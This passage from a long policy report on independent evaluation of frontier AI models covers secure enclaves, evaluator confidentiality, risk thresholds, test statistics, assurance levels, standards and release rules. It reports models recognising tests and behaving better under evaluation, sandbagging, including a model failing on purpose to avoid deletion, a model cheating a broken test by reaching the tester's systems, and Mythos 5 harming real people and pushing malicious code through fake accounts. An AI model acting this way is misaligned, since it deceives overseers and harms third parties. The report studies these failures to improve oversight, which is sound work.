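An enclave still requires some trust, because its protection fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude, if the chip's secrets leak, or if the approved software has a flaw. Researchers have found weaknesses in several earlier generations of the technology. The alternatives are further from use. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without ever decrypting it, would need less trust in hardware, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models.

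OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this kind of work, had already helped researchers study data they could not see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes its 2023 project with the French video platform Dailymotion, which let researchers use private data on what people were shown. In 2024 OpenMined tried the idea on AI evaluation with Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions, both organisations reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it.

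The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. With a real model and lawyers involved, the time spent reaching agreement would presumably grow much faster than the computing time.

The pilot was the first to show, with this hardware, that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and carry it out. It left most of the harder claims unproven. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The test was tiny and only ran questions through a model. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had not put any real secret at risk.

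### The 2026 pilot

A larger trial followed in 2026, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 August. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as a test in which the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage founded, tested it with questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of questions on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

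This trial is much better evidence than its predecessor because this time both sides had something to lose. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell had called enclaves the most promising way to protect the model and the tests, but they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. The trial showed that enclaves can handle at least one commercial model, on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

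But the evaluators still had to trust Google. Engineers found it too difficult to rewrite the software that runs Gemini using only open components, so some of Google's code went into the enclave without full inspection. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this and plan to fix it. Until they do, keeping the questions secret depends partly on Google's good faith, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary. Running the test on another company's cloud, with an independent body checking the enclave, would be a clear improvement.

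M would be harder to test this way. Its 400 gigabytes of active weights would fill five such chips, so running it would take at least six, and more if M has inactive parameters. Linking enclaves creates new ways for information to leak, which researchers have yet to study properly. The hospital test would also need a copy of a hospital network inside the sealed environment. In both pilots, evaluators only sent prompts and collected answers, so neither pilot showed that an evaluator could retrain a model or study its activations in secret. For now, enclaves are a good way to protect a fixed list of questions, but they have not been shown to work for deeper access.

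In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The work is meant to inform voluntary standards, so no developer has to use the results.

### Supervised rooms

A developer can instead invite evaluators to a secure room on its premises, where they could have full white-box access on machines without an outside connection. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use: escorts, background checks, rooms for reading documents, accounts that expire automatically, and records of every file a visitor opens.

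Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Its work shows that rivals can tolerate inspection of very sensitive facilities. However, the inspectors arrive under treaties, and a nuclear plant, unlike an AI model, cannot learn from their questions. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site testing to any remote method but thought it was not feasible at the time, because governments would resist foreign inspectors and no international body could send them. Voluntary visits proved easier to arrange, at least between American organisations, and METR's staff had desks at Anthropic by October 2026.

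Having evaluators work in a room on the developer's site protects the model's weights better than it protects the tests. The developer owns the computers, and probably the cameras, so it can see what the evaluators try. Guarding the room also can't stop people from remembering clever ideas they come across there.

### Confidentiality, clean teams and liability

Contracts also have to cover what evaluators remember. An evaluator that works for several developers may carry ideas between them without meaning to. A clean team reduces this risk. Its members see one company's secrets, do not share them with colleagues, and do not work for that company's competitors for a set period. Such teams are hard to staff in a small profession. An evaluator with 12 specialists and four clients could assign only three to each client, and none of them could help another team before a deadline. Casper and colleagues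 argue that evaluators may still be less of a risk than a developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

Some evaluators have begun to formalise these duties. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits access at the strictest level to certain people within the organisation. In 2025 METR also had an outside auditor examine the security of a platform it uses (*2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*). A Type 1 audit checks whether controls are well designed on a particular date, which is weaker evidence than checking how they operate over several months.

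Developers have reason to ask for more protection. Attackers stole a METR access key and used $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR, and nobody noticed for weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. The key gave access only to public models, and METR does not believe the attackers reached sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more serious.

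Few evaluators could compensate a developer for stolen weights, so liability can't fully cover such a loss. Unlimited liability would also drive small evaluators away. Compulsory insurance would be more realistic, with damages capped for honest mistakes but uncapped for deliberate theft. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality duties should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. An evaluator who finds that a company is hiding a serious danger needs a lawful way to tell a regulator.

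The duties should also bind the developer. M's company could promise not to train on the tests, to delete them afterwards, and to let only a clean team of its engineers, who have no part in training M, watch the evaluation. This team could step in if an evaluator misused M. The evaluator could include a few questions with distinctive false answers. If a later model gave those answers, somebody had probably broken the promise not to train on the tests.

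### How much secrecy an evaluation needs

Bucknall and colleagues argue that effective evaluation requires protecting both the developer and the evaluator, and that current methods neglect the evaluator. They are right about the neglect, since most proposals for secure access assume that the developer sees the whole audit. Evaluators who depend on voluntary agreements can hardly demand otherwise, because the developer can withdraw. They also warn that a badly written law could reverse the imbalance by forcing developers to accept insecure access.

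Calling secrecy "essential" overstates the need for it, though, since Apollo Research and METR have found serious problems in models without hiding their work in an enclave. Secrecy matters most for a fixed set of questions, which loses its value once the developer has trained on it. It matters less when experts improvise or retrain the model, because a developer can't prepare for every attempt even if it knows they are coming.

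Secrecy also has drawbacks, and Bucknall and colleagues discuss two. The first is that outsiders cannot judge a test they cannot see. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could assess evaluators and approve those that are good enough, and that evaluations could be more open in less sensitive fields. The second is that developers cannot help evaluators get the most out of a model, though Bucknall and colleagues argue that more access and information could replace much of that help. Their argument seems only partly true, since an evaluator with a week may not have time to rediscover what an engineer could explain in an hour. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and some sample questions, keep the rest secret, and release old questions when new ones replace them.

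Another proposal is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This would require no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

### When the developer refuses

Some access requests are unsafe, and evaluators are not always the best judges of which ones. Casper and colleagues want a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone rule on the objection, but they do not say who. Under voluntary arrangements, the developer decides whether to grant the request.

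In the European Union, the AI Office is the obvious choice, since it can already demand access for its own evaluations. Elsewhere a law would have to create the role. Whichever body has the role will need advice from security engineers who work for neither side, because otherwise it would have to take the developer's word about the danger. Under the Additional Protocol, a nuclear inspection agreement that many countries have signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a state may shield commercially sensitive details from inspectors only if they can still reach a credible conclusion. A similar rule would be useful for AI, requiring a developer that refused a request to offer another way to answer the same question.

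Slow disputes can also use up the time available for evaluation. If M's company refused on 18 January to let the evaluator retrain M, and the argument lasted ten business days, half of the evaluation period would be gone. The company should therefore have to object before access begins, and the adjudicator should extend the period for any later dispute.

Suppose the company says that retraining would create a version of M without safeguards, which somebody might steal. That danger is real, but the company could do the retraining on its own servers and delete the result. If it rejected this too, the adjudicator should ask what risk remained. A refusal would look like bad faith if the company could not name one, if it sold the same retraining service to customers, or if it objected only after the evaluator had found something worrying. So would a demand to read the secret questions as a condition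 of access. None of these would prove bad faith, since companies can be disorganised or overcautious. An adjudicator that kept a record of every refusal could compare developers and see whether one kept citing safety to refuse what its competitors routinely allowed.

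## What counts as an adequate evaluation

Suppose Model M's evaluator gets everything it asked for, works for 20 business days and reports that M is safe enough to release. Another competent team could spend the same 20 days and reach the opposite conclusion because it tested a different version, tried harder to elicit dangerous capabilities or tolerated less risk. A standard therefore has to specify, before the work begins, which risks to evaluate, which version and safeguards to test, how much effort to put into elicitation, what result counts as too dangerous, how much uncertainty is allowed and what the report must contain.

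### Risks, versions and products

An evaluator who works from a fixed list of dangers may miss one that is not on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks.

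In 2026, UK AISI discovered a danger it was not looking for while measuring how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could hack. The test asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. A report limited to hacking scores would have left out the testers' most important finding. A standard could prevent such omissions by requiring evaluators to report any serious danger they notice, even if they were not testing for it.

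UK AISI ran that test with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Switching the safeguards off is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the results do not show what an ordinary customer would get. A test of the protected product shows that, but reveals little about what would happen if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the weights. M's evaluator asked for both versions and should report their results separately. It should also record the tools, instructions and internet access that M had, because these can change M's behaviour as much as retraining does.

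A company can also choose which product to have tested. M's developer might sell M through a chat app with strict filters, an interface for programmers with lighter ones, and a service that lets customers retrain the model. If the evaluator tested only the app, the developer could truthfully say that M had passed an outside evaluation, and most readers would assume that the evaluation covered all three products. A standard should require a test of the least protected product that an ordinary customer can buy.

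### Whether the test measures the danger

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In a call for research proposals in early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy explained that a model's score should match how well or badly it performs the real task. Many tests fall short of this. A quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology, which many harmless people have, rather than the practical skills whose absence stops most would-be attackers. Open Philanthropy noted that Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, measured a precursor of catastrophic cyber ability but did not directly test whether a model could discover the most valuable unknown flaws.

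A test can also be so easy that most models pass and a high score no longer indicates danger, or so hard that every model fails until shortly before models become dangerous. Tests also go out of date quickly. When the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath appeared in late 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems, and within months OpenAI reported 25% for its o3 model. Open Philanthropy wanted tests hard enough to "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that the model could cause serious harm, whereas most tests at the time could at best rule a risk out.

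A model will score low even on a good test if the evaluator doesn't know how to get the best from it. The same weights perform very differently with better prompts, more computing time, software tools or some extra training. An evaluation therefore measures the model and the evaluator's skill together, and a low score could reflect a weakness in either. A standard cannot guarantee skill, but it can require a minimum, documented effort. For M, this could mean at least two specialists, a stated computing budget, the tools a real attacker would have, and scores for human novices and experts on the same tasks. If skilled humans with the same tools also failed, the test would probably be too hard to show much about M.

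Some tests are broken. UK AISI describes a cyber test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. If the model had given up, a careless evaluator might have recorded a failure and concluded that it was bad at hacking. Successful cheating can also inflate a score. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating, but treats the monitor's count as a minimum because some cheating may go unnoticed. Evaluators therefore need to show that each task can be solved, and read a sample of the records from both successes and failures.

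### Where to draw the line

A measurement can count as a pass or a fail only if someone has set a threshold, and companies have mostly avoided setting precise ones. All 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

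The researchers who gave these scores worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes stricter risk management, and judged the frameworks partly against practices from industries with decades of experience. But the finding about vague thresholds doesn't depend much on the scoring, because anyone can read the documents and see whether they contain numbers.

Stelling and colleagues favour pairing a threshold for danger with one for protection. For M, such a pair might require that if the model without safeguards breaks into the copy of a hospital network in more than 5% of attempts, its safeguards must withstand 100 hours of attack by specialists. The threshold should also leave a margin, because users will find better ways to use M after its release. These figures are arbitrary, and a regulator would have to justify the real ones by estimating how many attackers would try and how much harm they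 could do. Nobody can estimate this very precisely, but a rough published figure is better than the word "acceptable", because critics can argue with it and notice if somebody weakens it.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose the evaluator now tests M with its safeguards on. Each attempt asks for help in attacking a hospital, and the evaluator counts a harmful success whenever M gives help that would work. If M has a true success rate of *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

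*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 50 attempts produce no successes, the bound is about 5.8%, so the evaluator could not confidently rule out that M gives dangerous help once in every 17 or 18 requests. If 300 attempts produce no successes, the bound is about 1%.

| M's true rate | Attempts | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | About 60% |
| 1% | 300 | About 5% |
| 0.3% | 300 | About 41% |
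| 0.3% | 1,000 | About 5% |

A version of M that fails 1% of the time would pass a 50-attempt test more often than not. If 1,000 people a day asked it for such help after release, about ten would get it. If it failed 0.3% of the time, the evaluator would need about 1,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Small tests can also be unfair to the developer. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that M's rate is below 1%, and so requires 300 attempts with no successes. If M's true rate is 0.3%, well inside the limit, M will fail 59% of the time. The regulator could instead allow at most one success in 473 attempts, which gives the same confidence and raises M's chance of passing from 41% to about 59%. Larger samples cost more, but they reduce wrongful failures without making the rule more lenient.

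All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers will do. Both assumptions are doubtful. For example, if the evaluator made ten different requests five times each, and M always responded to the same request in the same way, the 50 attempts would count as only ten independent ones, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 5.8%.

Real attackers also change the wording after a failure, try again and tell one another what worked. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past M's safeguards every time. A test with 300 wordings chosen at random would miss it 97% of the time, and the evaluator would then report that M's failure rate was probably below 1%. Once somebody found the wording and posted it online, the safeguards would fail every time anyone used it.

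Safeguards are better measured by how much work it takes to defeat them. UK AISI records how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. This measure accounts for attackers who adapt, but it depends on the testers' skill, and several hours is not long for a criminal who stands to gain. Success rates remain useful for harms that arise in ordinary use, where nobody is searching for a weakness.

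### What the report has to say

An evaluation's conclusion should say what the evaluator did, so that a regulator can judge how much the result is worth. "Model M poses no significant cyber risk" would be a poor conclusion even if it were true, because it leaves this out. A better one would be: "Over ten days, two specialists made 300 attempts to get working help with attacks on hospital networks. They used the version of M supplied on 18 January, with its filters on, and no attempt succeeded. We did not retrain the model or test other kinds of attack."

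The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists common errors in reasoning from test results to claims of safety. They include treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there is none, choosing only the findings that support a conclusion, and assuming that attackers won't try simple techniques. A reviewer can catch these errors only if the evaluation report sets out the evidence and the argument. The report should give the number of attempts, the effort spent, failures and repeats, and anything the developer refused or redacted.

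### Four levels of assurance

Two reports can contain all of this and still deserve very different amounts of trust. An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion, based on how much the auditors examined and how. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels for AI, ranging from a short audit of one system to continuous checking that would work even if the company were lying.

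| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks | The system and some non-public information, with much taken on trust | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the system tested | Problems elsewhere in the company, and facts it leaves out |
| 2 | Months | Much more internal information, with less reliance on the company's word | Differences between what the company claims and what it does | Careful concealment |
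| 3 | A long engagement | Deep access across the company | Changes over time and most attempts to hide a problem | A well-organised deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Whatever is needed to check the company's statements independently | Deliberate deception | Very little, if the methods work |

After a level 1 audit of M, the auditors might conclude that specialists found no way to make the tested version attack a hospital. At level 2, they could add that the company had followed its own rules in deciding to release M, and that its records supported its public claims. At level 3, they might say with some confidence that staff were not using a more dangerous version of M internally. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough for an international treaty, so that one country could rely on it to show that a company in another country had no secret model above an agreed limit.

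Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. One level 1 audit would cost M's company 0.1% to 0.2% of its $300 million annual revenue. If it needed one for each of four releases a year, the total could reach $2.4 million, or 0.8% of revenue. That is affordable but noticeable for a company that may not yet make a profit. Even several level 2 audits a year would be a trivial expense for the largest developers.

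In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best that existing practice had achieved. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic later that year came closer to level 2 than earlier work, but it addressed a single question and did not measure the company against a standard. So at least one company has now given an outside evaluator level 2 access, but nobody appears to have published a full level 2 audit, and levels 3 and 4 are still only plans.

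Some evaluators want to build on the new access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators inside the company then try to verify or falsify them. This would make open-ended visits more like audits that end with a definite answer, though a company that claimed little would pass more easily. More than 100 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter published as the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who assess risks, and to be able to report directly to the company's board.

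Assurance levels are helpful mainly because they make a report harder to oversell. If M's company advertised a level 1 audit, a hospital thinking of buying M would know that the auditors had taken much of the company's account on trust. Customers may mistake "level 1" for a grade of the model's safety, but the level describes only the audit, and auditors could conclude from a thorough level 3 audit that a model was extremely dangerous.

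### Who is writing the standards

The AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent, including adequate time with the model, freedom from the developer's control, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published the standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use it.

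Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It has no specific question about people who have just left such a job or have an offer of one. METR could therefore truthfully answer "no" for its Anthropic study, despite the job talks it disclosed elsewhere in the report. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about interests over the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also rules out control by the developer under test but does not expressly rule out control by a competitor, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares a competitor held.

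The forum could and should close these gaps by adding a few questions. AEF-1's larger limitation is that it covers the conditions under which evaluators work but doesn't settle which tests they should run or what result is too dangerous. M's evaluator could meet all of these conditions and still use a quiz that measured the wrong thing.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance, which comes from the developers, covers method more fully than AEF-1 does, including how to repeat another team's test and how to review a safety argument. The forum suggests that for a model far from any dangerous threshold, it may be enough for outsiders to confirm selected parts of the developer's own work, while a model near a threshold may also need tests that the outsiders design themselves. This is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but it relies on the developer to judge how close the model is to the threshold.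 The guidance describes what member companies do or have considered, without requiring any of it, and leaves them to decide when an outside assessment is appropriate.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and were designed for systems with a single narrow use. They usually start by defining a product's intended purpose, which is easy for a program that reads X-rays and nearly impossible for a general-purpose model. The paper also separates problems that science has not solved from those where experts agree but companies have failed to act. This distinction helps lawmakers decide what to regulate now, since a law can require companies to follow agreed practice but cannot produce a scientific consensus.

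NIST has been drafting a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) as a "zero draft" for the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to develop. The outline describes a high-level framework that will not prescribe particular methods, because the methods are changing so fast. NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor once it hands over the draft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, asked in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models, since they raise problems that narrower systems do not.

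A draft ISO/IEC specification on checking AI systems covers techniques such as mathematical proof that a system has a required property, and simulation for machines such as self-driving cars. These techniques are valuable where engineers can define correct behaviour exactly, but nobody knows how to define, let alone prove, the property that a model will never help a criminal.

Europe needs standards most urgently because its law is already in force. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the code of practice until official European standards exist. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have worked mainly on the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on who is qualified to evaluate models with systemic risk, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external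 evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report is not binding, but it may influence how the Office interprets the code.

Government testers have also begun to write guidance together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, issued a best-practice document for outside evaluators in July. UK AISI hopes agreement among the institutes will make evaluations easier to compare. The members test models themselves, so their advice should be practical, but it too is voluntary.

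| Document | Who writes it | What it mainly settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Outside evaluators | Independence, access and disclosure | Choice of tests, thresholds, recent or future jobs |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Developers | Ways for outsiders to check or supplement a company's tests | Whether and when to use them |
| NIST draft | US agency, then ISO and IEC | A general framework for planning tests | Specific methods and limits |
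| ISO/IEC specification | International standards bodies | Techniques for checking AI systems in general | How to apply them to models like M |
| EU code of practice | Experts appointed by the Commission | Duty to use outside evaluators | What counts as qualified or state of the art |
| International network's guidance | Government institutes | Shared good practice | Any duty to follow it |

None of these documents specifies what level of danger is unacceptable, so a legislature cannot ensure that models are safe just by requiring developers to "meet the relevant standard."

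Waiting for complete official standards would be a mistake, because they usually take years to write and a test can become useless in months. Regulators could start by making the parts that change slowly compulsory. They already know enough to require evaluators to record the model version tested, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, the effort put into testing and any conflicts of interest. The choice of tests belongs in guidance that experts can revise several times a year.

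### Models that recognise a test

Even if a standard gets all of this right, the model could still undermine it, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) covers this among several trends that make oversight harder. In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

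A model can consider that it may be being tested without acting on that possibility. Anthropic has tried to measure how often models act on it by using interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model, then judging whether these were connected to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met this condition in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blog post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. This is a serious omission because readers need that information to interpret the rest of the safety results.

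Models often recognise that they are being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 could correctly identify evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%. An evaluator who searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests would therefore badly underestimate how often it recognised one.

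Recognising tests can greatly lower the harmful rate an evaluator measures. Suppose M recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well when it does, but otherwise does something harmful 5% of the time. The evaluator would see a harmful rate of 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. If M rarely suspected a test in ordinary use, the true rate there would be close to 5%. More attempts would only measure the misleading 1% more precisely. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this problem grows with capability, because more capable models are likely to be better at hiding that they recognise a test.

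Tests of ability are less exposed than tests of behaviour, because a model would have to do badly on purpose, or "sandbag", to spoil one. UK AISI found that models could do this when told to, but had no evidence of them trying it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the institute's December 2025 report. The IAPS article describes an experiment in which a model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although it had not been told to preserve itself. Evaluators should check for sandbagging, since it is possible in artificial conditions, but there is little sign so far that it has distorted many capability tests.

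Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In the British hacking incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model's reasons for believing this were invalid. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test, because it may be behaving well for that reason.

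Because of this difficulty, Anthropic and the government tester UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar tests. XenoSpectrum reports that they dispute whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but might not if the models had recognised the test. Two well-informed organisations with unusually good access could not settle the question, so a typical evaluator with a week would have little chance.

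Because models may recognise tests, evaluators make test tasks look more like ordinary work, search the model's internal state for awareness it does not express, and compare its behaviour when it does and doesn't seem to suspect a test. They also use evidence from outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and auditors who search for bad behaviour. Realistic tests help for a while, but developers' next models may recognise those too. A model is less likely to mistake real use for a test, but records of real use exist only after somebody has started using the model.

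M's evaluator could ask for a sample of records from the weeks when the company's own staff had been using M. If M behaved worse there than in the tests, the evaluator would have good reason to distrust the clean test results. If it behaved equally well, that would be moderately reassuring about accidents and hidden aims, but it would reveal almost nothing about misuse, since the company's engineers presumably don't try to misuse M. The report should state how often M appeared to recognise that it was being tested, how the evaluator measured this, and whether M behaved differently when it did.

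## From test result to decision

Suppose Model M's evaluator reports on 12 February 2027 that M, with its filters on, gave working help with attacks on hospital networks in six of 300 attempts. The company still wants to give M to its first partners on 1 March. The rule that links test results to release determines whether it may do so.

### Four possible rules

| Rule | Who has to prove the case | If the evaluator runs late | Appeal | Closest present scheme |
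|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify and proceed | The authority, after release | The model goes on sale | Against a later order to restrict or recall it | EU AI Act |
| Wait unless the authority objects | The authority, before release | The model goes on sale when the period ends | Against the objection | US framework under the June 2026 order |
| Official approval | The developer | The model waits | Against a refusal, usually in court | China's filing system |
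| Accredited evaluator's signature | The developer | The model waits, or the developer hires someone else | To the body that accredits evaluators | None for frontier models |

Under notify and proceed, the developer sends the authority its results and releases the model when it chooses. The European Union's system is close to this, because the AI Office can restrict a model but does not have to approve it before release.

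A waiting period gives the authority a chance to act before anyone is harmed. In large American mergers, the companies usually wait 30 days, and the government has to ask a court if it wants to block the deal. The US framework for AI models also allows up to 30 days, but it is voluntary, and the June order creates no formal power to object. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a few partners, it said the government supported a wider release "barring any concerns" from further testing, Axios reported. This was close to a waiting rule, but nobody had published the deadline or the grounds for an objection.

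When a model needs official approval, the developer cannot proceed until the regulator grants it. Belfield describes a version in which an unsatisfied regulator could, instead of refusing approval, demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data. Developers could appeal against a refusal, but judges tend to defer to technical agencies, and a court case could easily outlast a model's commercial life.

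The signature rule gives the decision to a private evaluator that a public body has accredited. European law uses a similar rule for many medical devices, including the breast implants whose maker TÜV Rheinland certified. Illinois will require private audits of AI developers, but it does not accredit the auditors or make release depend on the audits. A signature rule would give developers more reason than they have now to shop for a favorable opinion, so a developer that changes evaluators should have to disclose what the previous one found.

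### How American drug law moved from waiting to approval

American drug law has used two of these rules in turn. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug previously taken as tablets. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because its label wrongly called it an "elixir", a term for medicines containing alcohol.

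Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit an application with evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Kelsey repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, and each time the company had to resubmit, which restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress replaced automatic clearance with FDA approval and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

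The waiting rule kept thalidomide off the American market, but only because one official was stubborn. A busy reviewer, or one who gave in to the company's complaints, could have let the drug through by doing nothing.

The approval rule soon had critics too. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that several useful drugs had reached British patients years before American ones, a gap that became known as the drug lag. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half without making the remaining ones noticeably more effective. Defenders of the law replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. How much of the decline the law caused is still disputed, but few people now deny that delays can cause deaths. Regulators have a reason to underrate this harm, because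 the people who would have lived if a drug had been approved earlier are harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug.

AIDS patients made those people visible by protesting outside the FDA in 1988. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to meet deadlines, now generally ten months for a standard application and six for an urgent one. If it misses a deadline, the company still has to wait for approval. The deadlines may also do harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others, although the FDA disputed their data.

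Drug regulation is a more useful model for designing AI oversight institutions than for designing AI tests. Drug companies give a fixed chemical to hundreds or thousands of patients and measure what happens. AI evaluators usually have a few weeks, and the model may change after the test or detect that it is being tested. Many models would also no longer be worth selling by the end of a ten-month review.

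### What each error costs

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which five are unsafe to release. A test catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it stops four unsafe models, misses one and stops 9.5 safe ones. About 70% of the models it stops are therefore safe, mainly because unsafe models are rare. About 1.2% of the models that pass are unsafe, compared with 5% of those submitted.

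An evaluator can miss fewer unsafe models by lowering the score at which it flags a model, but this also delays more safe ones. Better access to the models can reduce both errors. The figures below, like those above, are invented.

| Test | Unsafe models stopped | Unsafe models missed | Safe models held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 5 | 0 |
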